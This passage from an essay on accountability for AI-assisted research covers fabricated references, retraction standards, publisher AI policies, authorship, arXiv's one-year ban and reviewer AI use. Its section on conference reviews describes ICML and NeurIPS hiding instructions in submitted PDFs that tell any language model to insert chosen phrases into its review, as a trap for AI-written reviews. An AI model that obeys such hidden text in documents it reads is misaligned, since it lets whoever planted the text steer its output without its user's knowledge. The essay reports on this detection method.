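Resnik and Topaz's approach resembles a test that publishers already use for faulty data and images. MDPI, in *Amending the Scientific Record*, considers a correction sufficient if the authors can fix the error without affecting the results or conclusion. Elsevier, in *Retractions in scientific publishing*, calls retraction a last resort and allows it for errors that affect the findings.

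In *A call to end the "impact on conclusions" test for retraction* (Retraction Watch, March 2026), a lawyer for the whistleblower Sholto David called for journals to abandon this test. The lawyer argued that people nearly always contest its results, and that authors often have a financial reason to stand by their conclusions. Authors can still use a corrected paper to persuade a funder that their next project is viable, but a retracted one is useless for that. The lawyer's example was a 2015 *Nature Medicine* article. In the second of its two corrections, the authors wrote that changes to multiple figures "do not impact the conclusions", without mentioning what they stood to gain from saying so.

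Researchers whose paper contains a false reference have the same incentive to call it incidental. But the test works better for references than for images, because an editor can read the sentence and see what depends on the source. Judging whether a faulty microscope image matters may require the original files and a specialist's knowledge. The lawyer's objection is therefore a good reason not to let researchers apply the test to their own paper, but a weaker reason to abandon it for references. An outside specialist could go through the paper and mark each claim that has lost its only support.

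Anyone who looks only at a paper's conclusions can also miss the harm an error does outside the paper. A side remark about a drug interaction may matter little to the authors but be exactly what a pharmacist is looking for. Other authors may also copy a false reference once it is published, as Zhao and colleagues found. So when a journal corrects a paper, it should also remove the false reference from the online text and from the data it sends to indexes.

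*Disability Studies Quarterly* retracted an article over six false citations, even though its conclusions may not have depended on them. The author had added them all after the first round of peer review and confirmed using AI to generate a list of references to "bolster" the article's citations. The argument had probably existed without them, so Resnik might have accepted a correction. The editors still had a reasonable case for retraction, since the author had padded the evidence after the first reviewers had read the article, and the journal prohibited AI-generated content apart from approved illustrations of AI itself.

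### What publishers have done

By February 2026, publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the papers in the *Lancet* audit. For most of the papers, nobody had yet considered whether to correct or retract them. Many were recent, and in most cases probably nobody had reported the problem. The *Lancet* published the audit in May, and publishers may have acted on more of the papers since.

Still, the figure is low even by the more lenient standard. If 91% of the papers had one or two false references, about 250 had three or more. Publishers had acted on only about 45 papers, so at least 200 of those 250 had been neither corrected nor retracted. Topaz also wanted corrections for the papers with one or two false references.

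Journals can be slow to act even after a reader publicly reports a problem. Among papers that drew comments on PubPeer and were later retracted, the median time from first comment to retraction was 10 months. This figure excludes papers whose journals never acted. Chescheir told Retraction Watch that COPE had set no deadline because cases vary so much in how long they take. Grey thinks that once an editor has decided to retract, the notice should appear within a few weeks.

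*DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* has taken far longer. On 13 November 2025 it published a paper that criticised PubPeer as open to "misuse". Five of the 17 references appeared not to exist, and three more had wrong links or identifiers, according to Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025). One was a supposed 2019 article in *Nature* by Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch and a volunteer board member of PubPeer's foundation. Others named well-known critics of bad science, including Elisabeth Bik. The false references were central to the paper's subject, so both Bauchner and Rivara's rule and Resnik's would favour retraction.

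Six days after publication, the journal added an editor's note promising action after further investigation. The editor-in-chief, Mohammad Abdollahi, was also the paper's last author. He told Retraction Watch that he had been "really blind to the submission process" and that the problem arose because two co-authors had used ChatGPT to check the references for mistakes. The authors had disclosed using an AI tool only for "partial language editing". Springer Nature, which publishes the journal for Tehran University of Medical Sciences, called the case complex, partly because an outside party owns the journal.

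Almost a year later, the journal still had not updated the article, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026). Under COPE's guidelines, Abdollahi should not make the decision, and an inquiry that long calls for at least an expression of concern. Three editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* were in a similar position after co-writing an editorial in which at least nine of 31 references were faulty, according to Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references*.

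Some journals retract, as one did with an article defending private equity's role in autism services. Reporters who checked its reference list could not find 22 of the 36 cited titles, according to The Transmitter's *Article defending private equity involvement in autism services retracted*.

Delay makes a notice less useful because other researchers may already have built on the paper. Orrall, in *Integrity concerns fail to slow citation of problematic papers*, reported on a study of one author's clinical trials, published in 65 journals. Researchers kept citing the trials after journals had flagged or retracted them, probably because the trials were already embedded in the literature. Jodi Schneider, who studies information quality at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, doubts that one author's work is typical.

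### Telling people who have been falsely cited

A false reference usually names a real researcher, who may never find out. After retracting the article, the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to all six scholars the article had falsely cited, including Richardson, to apologise and tell them about the retraction. Richardson suspects that most hallucinated citations are never discovered, Retraction Watch reported.

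There are good reasons to make such emails routine. A false citation can credit people with views they do not hold. The one in *DARU* did this to Oransky, in a paper attacking a site he helps to run. A research integrity report commissioned by the Australian government also credited him and his co-founder, Adam Marcus, with a chapter they did not write. People who are falsely cited can confirm at once that they never wrote the work, whereas an editor might spend an hour searching archives. They may also know of other papers that cite it.

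## What named authors answer for

COPE, ICMJE, the large publishers and arXiv agree that a paper's named authors are responsible for everything in it, including whatever an AI tool wrote. They disagree much more about what authors must disclose, which uses of AI to ban, and how to treat authors who break the rules.

Most of these organizations changed their rules in 2026. In January, ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations for medical journals. arXiv announced a penalty for unchecked AI output in May, and Elsevier revised its policy over the summer. The JAMA journals updated theirs in August, and *Springer Nature Journal Policies* (2026) is also dated August. COPE's position dates from February 2023.

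| Body | Who answers | What authors must disclose | Banned uses | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPE | The authors, for all content | Which tool they used and how, in the methods section | AI as an author | None of its own; journals decide |
| ICMJE | The human authors | Any AI use, in the cover letter and the paper | AI as an author; AI output as a primary source | Corrective action; hiding AI use may count as misconduct |
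| Springer Nature | The authors; accountability is "non-transferable" | AI use, including copy editing, in a declaration at the end | AI as an author; AI reasoning passed off as human; most AI images | No fixed penalty |
| Elsevier | Each co-author | Tool, purpose and degree of oversight; not basic grammar checks | AI as an author; AI-made or AI-altered research images, such as microscopy | Possible rejection for fabricated references |
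| *Science* | The authors | Tool, version and exact prompt | AI as an author; citing an AI as a source | Editors may decline the paper |
| PNAS | The authors, who must verify AI output | AI use on text | AI images, unless the software is the object of study | Retraction, in the commentary's case |
| JAMA | The authors, for all content | Tool, version, maker, dates, and where and how they used it | AI-made references, opinion pieces, letters, clinical images and replies to reviewers | At the editors' discretion |
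| arXiv | Every listed author individually | Significant use of text-generating AI | AI as an author; unchecked AI output | One-year ban, then restrictions |

The entry for *Science* is the least certain because it draws on *Journal-policy landscape on AI authorship*, a fact sheet whose compiler marked the quotation from the journal as unverified.

Publishers have different rules on using AI for references, the most common source of provable errors. Having Copilot format references, as the PNAS authors did, would now break a JAMA journal's rules even if every reference were correct. Authors submitting to these journals may not use AI to generate or format references and should use an ordinary reference manager, according to RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026). Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* lets authors use AI for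 the same job if they declare it and check the results. Springer Nature also allows it if authors verify every citation, according to *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers*.

JAMA's ban is easy for authors to follow, because a reference manager can format their references without guesswork. But a correct list doesn't show which program formatted it, so editors will usually be able to enforce the ban only after finding a false reference, which already gives them grounds to act.

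JAMA is also unusual in banning AI drafts of opinion pieces and letters. Its editors had noticed a surge of both, often from people with no expertise in the topic. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) quotes the editors as holding authors responsible for the accuracy of all content, whether or not AI helped produce it.

arXiv is the only one of the eight with a fixed penalty. COPE (2023) calls authors "liable for any breach of publication ethics", but it means that journals can hold them to account. It is not claiming that authors owe anyone compensation, which depends on the law and on what they have promised in their publishing contracts.

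### Whether an AI system can be an author

COPE and ICMJE both exclude AI tools from authorship because the tools cannot meet its requirements. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* states that chatbots cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. COPE adds that an AI system is not a legal entity, so it cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licences.

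AI systems can now do a good deal of the explaining and some of the correcting that accountability requires. A model may well explain a step in a proof better than the person who submitted the paper. But it cannot accept consequences. If arXiv banned a model for a year, nothing would change for the model, and researchers would go on using it. COPE's legal argument is weaker, since a legislature could give AI systems legal personality, though that alone would not give them anything to lose.

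A byline also tells readers whose ideas they are reading, and the case for crediting AI rests on this function. Ross King, who led the Robot Scientist project, describes two of its machines in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026). One, Adam, studied the functions of yeast genes. It represented competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King considers it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way.

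If a student had proposed the hypothesis, leaving the student off the paper would be a serious wrong. ICMJE's authorship criteria do not allow it, because anyone who makes a substantial contribution to the design of the work must get the chance to help write and approve the paper, and so to qualify as an author. Although a machine has no career to harm, a researcher who takes sole credit for a hypothesis that a machine proposed also misleads readers.

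At a panel of journal editors in August 2026, an audience member asked how journals should assign credit when an AI system produces correct and creative research but cannot be a co-author (Yan, Glickman and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI in Publishing*). Lan Wang, a former co-editor of the *Annals of Statistics*, and Minge Xie, who co-edits a statistics journal, accepted that AI may eventually supply a major share of a paper's intellectual content, but neither had a way to fit that into current authorship rules.

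It is probably best to separate credit from accountability. ICMJE already does this for people, since contributors who meet only some of its authorship criteria go into the acknowledgments. Authors can likewise state in the methods section that a particular model proposed the hypothesis. Springer Nature in effect requires this, because it bans authors from presenting AI-generated hypotheses or conclusions as human-derived. The statement would be more useful than a byline for the model, because it can give the model's version and contribution, and perhaps one day a standard identifier. A byline would also let the human authors blame the model, which could not respond.

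On a strict reading, ICMJE's criteria can still leave a paper with no author, even if it is correct and important. Suppose an AI system has the idea, does the analysis and writes the draft, and a researcher reads the result and submits it. The system doesn't qualify because it cannot be accountable, and the researcher doesn't qualify because they made no substantial contribution to the design, data or analysis. Some panellists at the August meeting were open to separate outlets for such work. Wang mentioned AiraXiv, a preprint platform that accepts papers by both humans and AI systems. An outlet like that would still need someone to answer readers' questions.

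### What "full responsibility" covers

arXiv tells authors that by signing a paper, each of them takes full responsibility for all its contents, however they were generated. Taken literally, that includes errors that no reasonable check would have found.

ICMJE's requirement is narrower. Under the last of the four criteria in *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author agrees to ensure that questions about the accuracy or integrity of the work are investigated and resolved. Keeping this promise depends on how the author responds to questions, whether or not the paper is correct. An author who ignores a reader's request for the data, for example, breaks it even if the paper is right. *The Human Guarantee* (Zaccagnino, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), an open letter from early-career geoscientists, similarly asks authors to use defensible procedures and be honest about uncertainty,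 but accepts that signing a paper cannot guarantee that every conclusion will hold.

Researchers have long faced the same question with statistical software. In 2016, Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson reported that AFNI, a widely used program for analysing brain scans, had contained a bug for 15 years that made chance patterns more likely to pass as real findings. Scientists who had used AFNI in good faith had done what their field expected, and hardly anyone would call them careless. They still had to answer to readers for their papers by rerunning the analysis and reporting whether the result held up.

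Excel has long converted some gene names into dates, so that SEPT2 becomes 2 September. Researchers published a warning about this in 2004, but in 2016 Mark Ziemann and colleagues found the error in about a fifth of papers that came with gene lists in Excel files. Authors could have caught these errors by reading through the column of gene names.

An invented reference is much closer to the Excel error than to the AFNI bug, because the failure is well known and a search takes a minute. Checking also matters more with AI tools than with statistical packages. Thousands of people run the same version of a statistics program, so one person who finds a bug protects everyone else. A chatbot's answer to one researcher's prompt may never have appeared before, in which case nobody else has tested it.

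Which checks are reasonable depends on the task. For code, Elsevier applies the same standards of validity and reproducibility whether or not AI helped to write it. For mathematics, Wang warned that an AI-generated proof can be confidently worded yet contain an error that authors and reviewers miss. Authors can now check the proof in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer verify every step. As Zaccagnino and colleagues point out, authors still have to make sure that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper.

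The standard may also change as tools improve. Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, writes that references from ChatGPT 5.4 are almost all correct. If so, authors may eventually be entitled to trust them as they trust a calculator. That would be premature now, because an earlier orthopaedics test of ChatGPT-5 found a wrong PubMed ID in more than a third of references.

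"Full responsibility" therefore makes most sense as a duty to explain and correct any error, whatever its cause, while blame depends on whether a reasonable check would have caught it. On that view, Topaz and the PNAS authors both owed their journals a correction, but only the PNAS authors deserved blame.

### Why disclosure does not shift responsibility

Journals hold authors responsible for AI-assisted text even when they disclose the tool, rather than leaving readers to decide how far to trust it. In Elsevier's suggested declaration, authors name the tool and their reason for using it, and state that they reviewed the output and take full responsibility for the article. JAMA and Springer Nature also require authors to accept responsibility when they disclose. An author who signs such a statement without checking the output adds a false claim to the paper.

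Authors should remain responsible for errors after disclosing AI use because they have the files, the sources and perhaps the chat log, while readers have only the finished paper and would each have to repeat the same check. If disclosure did move responsibility, nobody would be responsible, since the tool cannot be accountable and the vendor did not submit the paper. Leung (2026), writing for the publisher JMIR in *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality*, also insists that AI assistance does not transfer responsibility.

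Disclosing AI use can clear authors of hiding it, but editors still judge the work on its merits. Xie told the August panel about a submission whose authors had openly used AI to generate the study design and the simulation. It looked complete but lacked depth. Yan and colleagues contrast it with a manuscript that Xie had rejected because it contained a fabricated reference.

FAccT, a computer science conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, prohibited authors from using language models to generate text for its 2026 conference. Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Preparing for FAccT 2027* that authors may use AI to create content for the 2027 conference if they disclose it, and that they remain fully responsible for the work.

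Disclosure shows reviewers and readers where to look. If authors disclose in the methods section that AI wrote the analysis code, a reviewer can ask to see the code and the tests. A statement that the authors used AI "in the preparation of this manuscript" gives a reviewer almost nothing to act on. Xexéo proposes that authors describe AI use by section or even by paragraph, recording separately how the text was produced and how a person evaluated it. The record of who evaluated the text matters most for accountability, and current declarations usually reduce it to a stock phrase.

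Authors cannot always keep detailed records. Another audience member at the panel had consulted many models over about a hundred exchanges and could no longer reconstruct them. Paul Albert, co-editor-in-chief of *Statistics in Medicine*, advised simply reporting that broad pattern. Yulin Hswen, an associate editor at JAMA, wanted authors to report the tool, version, prompts and dates, because other researchers need them to evaluate and reproduce the work. Elsevier asks authors to keep a separate record of the model, the prompts and the evidence of their own editing, and to supply it if an editor asks.

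The rules on minor uses of AI keep changing. An earlier version of Springer Nature's guidance, *AI guidance for our researchers and communities*, exempted AI copy editing from declaration, but the publisher now wants authors to declare it. Elsevier and JAMA still exempt basic grammar and spelling checks. Elsevier authors must disclose AI use once a tool makes substantive changes to the structure or content of the text, according to Zhang (2026) in *Updated generative AI policies for journals*.

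RheumNow reports that very few authors disclose AI use, partly because some fear that editors will hold it against them. ICMJE warns that hiding AI use may count as misconduct in some circumstances. But authors who hide it run that risk mainly if something else goes wrong, while those who disclose it may face a suspicious reviewer every time. Editors who want honest declarations should not treat them as grounds for doubt.

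### Papers with several authors

ICMJE reserves authorship for people who meet all four of its criteria. They must have contributed substantially to the work's design or data, drafted the text or revised it critically, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work. ICMJE added the accountability criterion in 2013.

A biologist who contributes one experiment to a large study cannot check the statistics, and ICMJE does not require it. It does expect authors to be able to name the co-authors responsible for each other part, and to have confidence in the integrity of those co-authors' contributions. Any author should therefore be able to tell an editor who assembled the reference list. If that person used a chatbot, someone should also be able to say who checked the result. Before chatbots, co-authors could reasonably assume that a colleague's references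 existed, because hardly anyone would invent one by accident.

ICMJE also describes a corresponding author, who deals with the journal and should stay available after publication to answer criticism. This person is not necessarily a guarantor, since a junior researcher may handle the correspondence without having seen the raw data or having the standing to question a senior colleague's section.

The idea of a guarantor owes much to a 1997 proposal in JAMA. Drummond Rennie, a deputy editor of the journal, and his coauthors Veronica Yank and Linda Emanuel argued that readers could no longer tell from a list of authors who had done what. They wanted journals to list contributors instead of authors and describe each person's work. Some contributors would also serve as guarantors, having taken part in enough of the project to vouch for all of it.

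Many journals adopted the first half of the proposal, most commonly through CRediT, a list of 14 standard roles such as conceptualization, formal analysis and writing the original draft. CRediT was designed for human contributors and, as Xexéo notes, cannot describe what happened to a particular paragraph. None of its roles covers checking references, and a contributor can hold several without vouching for the rest of the paper. Fewer journals adopted the guarantor, who is more useful for settling who answers for an error, though *The BMJ* requires one.

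Contributor lists also don't settle who deserves to be an author. The Council of Science Editors warns in *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities* that ICMJE's criteria are not always practical, because contributions differ so much between disciplines. Still, journals could improve matters with little effort by adding a line to the contributor statement that names the person who checked every reference against its source.

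### arXiv's one-year ban

In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computing section, announced that authors of papers with unchecked AI output would face a one-year ban. arXiv does not consider this a new rule. According to CERN Courier (2026), it regards the ban as a way of enforcing its existing standards on content. The process works as follows:

1. A detection program flags a suspicious submission, or a reader files a complaint about a paper that arXiv has already posted.
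2. arXiv looks for "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check what a language model produced. Dietterich's examples are hallucinated references and leftover remarks from the model, such as an offer to revise a summary or a note telling the authors to fill in the real numbers.
3. arXiv's staff decide the case, and the authors can appeal.
4. If the finding stands, all the listed authors lose the right to submit for a year.
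5. After the year, authors can ask for reinstatement. Dietterich's announcement required their later papers to have been accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed venue first.

arXiv seems to apply the last step more flexibly than Dietterich announced. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier in July that arXiv imposes the peer-review condition in "a number of cases", depending on the reason for the suspension. It typically lifts the condition after three such papers.

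arXiv also makes two exceptions to joint responsibility. If someone added a colleague's name without permission, that colleague has not consented to the paper and does not share responsibility for it. Sigurðsson calls adding names in this way a major form of misconduct, which arXiv would generally refer to the universities concerned. In a collaboration of thousands, arXiv would leave it to the collaboration to identify and discipline the member who posted the paper without clearance, though it might suspend that person as well.

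Dietterich justifies the ban by saying that if the authors did not check the model's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". A leftover remark telling authors to insert real numbers is very good evidence that the output was not checked. A single hallucinated reference is weaker evidence, because even a careful author can miss one or copy it from someone else's paper. arXiv would do better to require either several false references or one together with other signs of neglect before imposing a ban, and to let authors show on appeal how they checked.

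Research integrity specialists have mostly welcomed the ban but doubt that arXiv can enforce it. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin told Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that there are many rules and few ways to enforce them, and that the ban is aimed mainly at paper mills. Reese Richardson of Northwestern University pointed out that thousands of arXiv manuscripts a year probably contain hallucinated references. Staff and volunteers would have to decide each case and handle the appeals, and arXiv received more than 30,000 submissions in March. He argued that authors will have little reason to worry if arXiv pursues only a few cases. His objection is strong, since the best checkers still flag many genuine references and someone has to examine every flag by hand.

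### Whether every author should pay

The best argument for penalising every author is that arXiv cannot find out who was at fault, because it has no power to question people or search their files. If it banned only the guilty author, teams would have an incentive to blame someone, probably the most junior member. A shared penalty also gives each author a reason to ask how the reference list was made instead of assuming that somebody else has checked it. It also makes signing a paper risky, which is overdue in fields where senior researchers routinely sign work they have barely read.

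A joint penalty also falls on people who did nothing wrong. A statistician who joins a medical study may never see the final reference list and would have no reason to suspect an error in it. The total punishment grows with the size of the team rather than the seriousness of the error. With a one-year submission ban for each author, the same false reference leads to two years of bans in total for a pair and ten for a team of ten.

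The risk of a ban also rises with the number of papers a person signs. Suppose that one paper in 277 has a fabricated reference, as in the biomedical audit for early 2026, that every paper is equally likely to have one, and that arXiv catches every such paper. A researcher who signs two papers a year then has a less than 1% chance of being banned that year, while one who signs 20 has a chance of about 7%. Some people would welcome this as a check on overproduction, but it would also heavily affect the heads of large laboratories and, through them, the students whose papers they co-sign.

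The paper on Hong Kong's fertility shows that a university can treat two authors differently. 李 and 梅 report that the professor gave up positions of trust, even if he had never worked on the reference list, while the doctoral student faced disciplinary procedures.

Under a rule like arXiv's, the student and the professor would both have been banned for a year. The ban would probably have hurt the student more, even though the student had less power over how the group worked. A doctorate lasts only a few years, and a student needs papers to get a first job, while the professor has tenure or something close to it and a long list of publications. Penalizing the student alone would have been worse, since it is usually a supervisor's job to teach students how to check sources. The institution would have to decide separately whether a supervisor's failure to do so can amount to research misconduct.

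A university can distinguish between two authors by interviewing them and reading their drafts, but arXiv has only the paper. This suggests a middle course, in which every author shares the duty to correct an error, and a ban applies to every author unless the team can document who introduced the error and who was supposed to check. arXiv already does something similar for collaborations of thousands, since it relies on them to find the person responsible. A team of ten with good records seems to deserve the same consideration. The main danger is that senior authors would write the records to blame their students, so arXiv should accept only statements made at submission, before anyone knew of the error.

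### Explaining the work on video

Conferences can also ask authors to show that they understand a paper before it is accepted. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every submission to its 2027 edition to come with a video in which an author explains the work. All listed authors must be human and are fully responsible for the paper. They may use AI but must disclose any substantive use.

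One reason given in STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* is that AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why they matter. Authors who do this probably could not answer questions at the conference, which exists partly so that researchers can meet and learn from each other. The organisers also feared a flood of submissions. They expected 1,200 to 1,600 in 2027, up from about 800 for each of the two previous editions. By November, the public list of submissions had reached 1,665.

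The video should last 20 to 30 minutes and show at least one listed author. Authors may use AI to prepare slides or edit the recording, but a person must give the talk. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the speaker should explain the problem, the main results and the ideas behind the proofs, and may not use the video to add a missing proof or correct an error. If the authors do not upload a video, STOC treats the paper as withdrawn. Reviewers do not have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

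Other STOC rules support this one. Reviewers can see authors' names, partly because the organisers think authors should stand behind their work. Nobody may be an author on more than five submissions. Authors must also post every paper publicly on arXiv before the deadline. An author serving a one-year arXiv ban would therefore have trouble submitting to STOC as well, unless the programme chair granted an exception, so the ban can affect an author more than arXiv intended.

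The video tests whether an author can explain a paper's claims, a part of accountability that a signed form cannot show. It suits theoretical computer science, where a paper's value depends on its ideas and proofs. At the August panel, Albert described postdoctoral researchers who brought him plausible AI-generated material and could not explain it when he questioned them. The panel also discussed having authors defend their papers in public, and Mark Glickman, a statistician at Harvard, cautioned that this could disadvantage less confident speakers. STOC reduces that risk by ignoring production quality and keeping the videos private, but a reviewer could still mistake nervousness or a strong accent for a lack of understanding.

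The workload is manageable if reviewers share it, since watching 1,665 videos of 25 minutes each takes about 690 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 programme committee members. But watching is optional, so reviewers will probably turn to the video mainly when they already suspect that the authors do not understand the paper. Newcomers whose names the committee does not know are the most likely to face that suspicion.

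Only one author has to appear, so the others could sign without understanding the paper. The video also does little to catch factual errors. The two PNAS authors could probably have talked knowledgeably for half an hour about immune tissue in the ageing brain, even though most of their references did not exist.

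## What reviewers, editors and publishers answer for

Authors answer for everything in a paper. Reviewers, editors and publishers have narrower responsibilities, and none of them guarantees that the paper is correct. Reviewers promise to give honest, expert advice in confidence. Editors decide what to publish. Publishers run checks on manuscripts and maintain the published record, which includes correcting it when something turns out to be false.

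COPE's guidelines ask peer reviewers to review only work they are competent to judge, declare competing interests, and keep the manuscript confidential. Reviewers may not involve anyone else, even a junior colleague, without the editor's permission. COPE's 2011 code of conduct for editors made them accountable for everything their journals published. No editor can verify every claim in a journal, so in practice an editor meets that duty by keeping sound procedures and dealing with errors.

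ICMJE has warned reviewers since 2023 that confidentiality may rule out uploading a manuscript to AI software. It tells them to ask the journal before using AI in a review, and reminds them that AI output can sound authoritative and still be wrong. It gives editors a similar warning about confidentiality when they use AI to process manuscripts. In January, ICMJE (2026) gathered its AI rules into one section, with separate parts for reviewers and editors, and made editors responsible for ensuring that others use AI properly.

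The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) prohibits the scientists who review its grant applications from using generative AI for their critiques. When it introduced the ban in 2023, it argued that reviewers cannot know where an AI tool sends an application or who will see it later.

### Why most of the rules concern confidentiality

A reviewer who pastes a manuscript into a chatbot gives it to a company that nobody authorised to see it. At the August panel of journal editors, Paul Albert compared this to giving the paper to an unapproved colleague. Yan and colleagues report that Yulin Hswen of JAMA treated it mainly as a legal and intellectual-property matter, since authors keep the rights to their text.

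Many journals restrict reviewers' use of AI according to what happens to the manuscript, not how well the AI reviews, which suggests that bad reviews aren't their main concern. Wiley forbids reviewers to upload a manuscript but lets them use AI to polish their own thoughts. The journal *Operations Research* bans uploads to systems that retain the data or train on it. The same model could give equally good advice whether or not these rules allow its use.

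The evidence on quality is also mixed. According to Jones (2026), in *AI Article Review "Better Than Humans at Their Best"*, two Harvard professors who run a peer-review service concluded that AI reviews are now better than the best human ones by every measure. One of them had set out to prove the value of human reviewers. Ananya (2026), in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, reported in July that such tools have problems. Even if the professors are right, a reviewer would still have to hand over somebody else's unpublished work to get such a review.

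Publishers could remove this obstacle. A journal could run its own secure model, as Lan Wang suggested at the panel, or let authors choose between human-only and AI-assisted review, which Minge Xie described as still under debate. For its 2026 edition, the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence tried adding clearly labelled AI reviews, without scores or recommendations, to the human ones.

A second objection would hold even if confidentiality were perfect. An editor picks a reviewer for that person's judgement, and a report generated by a model and signed by a professor misleads the editor about whose judgement it is. *AI's latest casualty*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that peer review breaks when nobody can trace a judgement to the person who made it. Albert asked, half in jest, why a journal would need the nominal reviewer at all if its editor could get the same report directly.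 An editor who did so would at least know that a model had generated it.

### How conferences policed AI-written reviews

Machine-learning conferences have gone furthest in enforcing rules on reviewers. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) let reviewers for its 2026 conference use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the output. In November 2025, after complaints about AI-written papers and reviews, ICLR said it would reject papers that used AI extensively without disclosure or contained hallucinated references. Reviewers who posted very poor reviews, with false claims or invented references, could have their own submissions rejected. ICLR used AI detectors to pick out suspicious cases but acted only if a senior researcher overseeing the reviews found concrete evidence.

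The penalty for false claims in reviews protects authors as well as editors. An author who wants to satisfy a reviewer may cite a paper the reviewer recommends, and if the reviewer's chatbot invented that paper, the false reference appears under the author's name.

ICLR eventually rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions for procedural or content violations of all kinds, without saying how many involved AI. Pangram, which sells an AI detector, ran it on the conference's reviews and classed 15,899 of them, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. As a control, Pangram ran the detector on human-written reviews from 2022, and it classed none of them as fully AI-generated. Widespread false positives are therefore unlikely, but the 21% is not a count of violations, because ICLR permitted disclosed AI use. The detector also cannot distinguish a reviewer who delegated the whole job from one who read the paper,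 made notes and had a model write them up.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) offered reviewers two policies for 2026. Policy A banned language models. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to judge the paper or write the review. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, explain that the organisers chose this approach after surveying past reviewers. In the second survey, which drew only 74 replies, about 40% strongly preferred Policy A as reviewers and about 30% strongly preferred Policy B. About half would demand Policy A for their own papers. The organisers assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or had no preference.

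To detect reviews written with a language model, the organisers then drew up a list of 170,000 phrases, picked two at random for each paper, and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any language model to include both in its review. The chance of picking a particular pair was below one in ten billion, so a reviewer would hardly ever use both by coincidence. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had only remarked on the hidden text. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) puts the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001.

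The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 people, about 1% of all reviews. ICML deleted these reviews and removed the 51 reviewers who had more than half of their reviews caught. It also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions. The organisers stressed that they were judging only the breach of a promise, not the quality of the reviews or anyone's intentions.

The true number of breaches was surely higher. In tests, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but a reviewer could avoid detection by removing the instruction or rewording the output, and people knew about it for almost the entire review period. It mainly caught reviewers who pasted in a PDF and copied out the answer.

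ICML required each submission's authors to nominate one of themselves as a reviewer. If that person broke the rule, ICML rejected the paper, which penalized the co-authors too. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows an even harsher penalty, rejecting every submission on which a negligent reviewer is an author. Penalizing co-authors this way is easier to defend than arXiv's ban on all of a paper's authors, since the co-authors had put the reviewer forward. But a student whose supervisor took the role and then reviewed carelessly would have had little say in the matter.

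The remaining 108 reviewers had no paper at stake as nominated reviewers, so ICML could punish them only by discarding their reviews or removing them. Most journals are always limited to those penalties. Hswen told the August panel that JAMA records concerns about reviewers, including suspected AI use, but that proof is difficult and good reviewers are scarce. Wang has to invite about five people to get two reviews. Albert once received an evidently AI-generated report that recommended acceptance, and had to decide whether he could still use it.

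The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) also hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers in 2026, to enforce a ban on uploading them to chatbots. Some reviewers objected, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). Sören Auer of Leibniz University Hannover said that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the relationship that reviewing depends on. When he converted one paper to a Word file, the hidden text became visible, and he at first rejected the paper because he thought its authors had planted it. He withdrew the rejection after finding the same thing in a second paper.

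Nihar Shah, who ran the ICML operation, reported overwhelming support from researchers tired of pasted-in reviews. His method uses a random pair of phrases that belongs to one paper, which is much stronger evidence than a phrase any human reviewer might write. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the same prompt in all four NeurIPS papers she was reviewing, and one of the phrases it asked for was "The claims of the paper". A conference that uses such traps should warn reviewers that the organisers may have planted hidden text, so that nobody else makes Auer's mistake.

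### Fabricated citations that reviewers missed

Reviewers rarely catch fabricated references, even at AI conferences. In January 2026, GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, reported at least 100 fabricated citations in about 50 of the 4,841 papers that NeurIPS had accepted for 2025. A month earlier it had scanned 300 submissions to ICLR 2026 and reported more than 50. Three to five experts had reviewed each of those submissions, and most had not noticed the fabrications. Some of the submissions had scores high enough for acceptance.

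GPTZero had a product to promote, and 300 submissions are a weak basis for estimating an overall rate. The NeurIPS audit covered only accepted papers, so it would have missed any that were rejected because reviewers spotted fabricated references.

Zhao and colleagues' comparison of preprints with their journal versions is a fairer test. Since 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the journal versions, reviewers caught at most about one in seven, and fewer if authors found some of the errors themselves. The comparison still leaves out papers that journals rejected.

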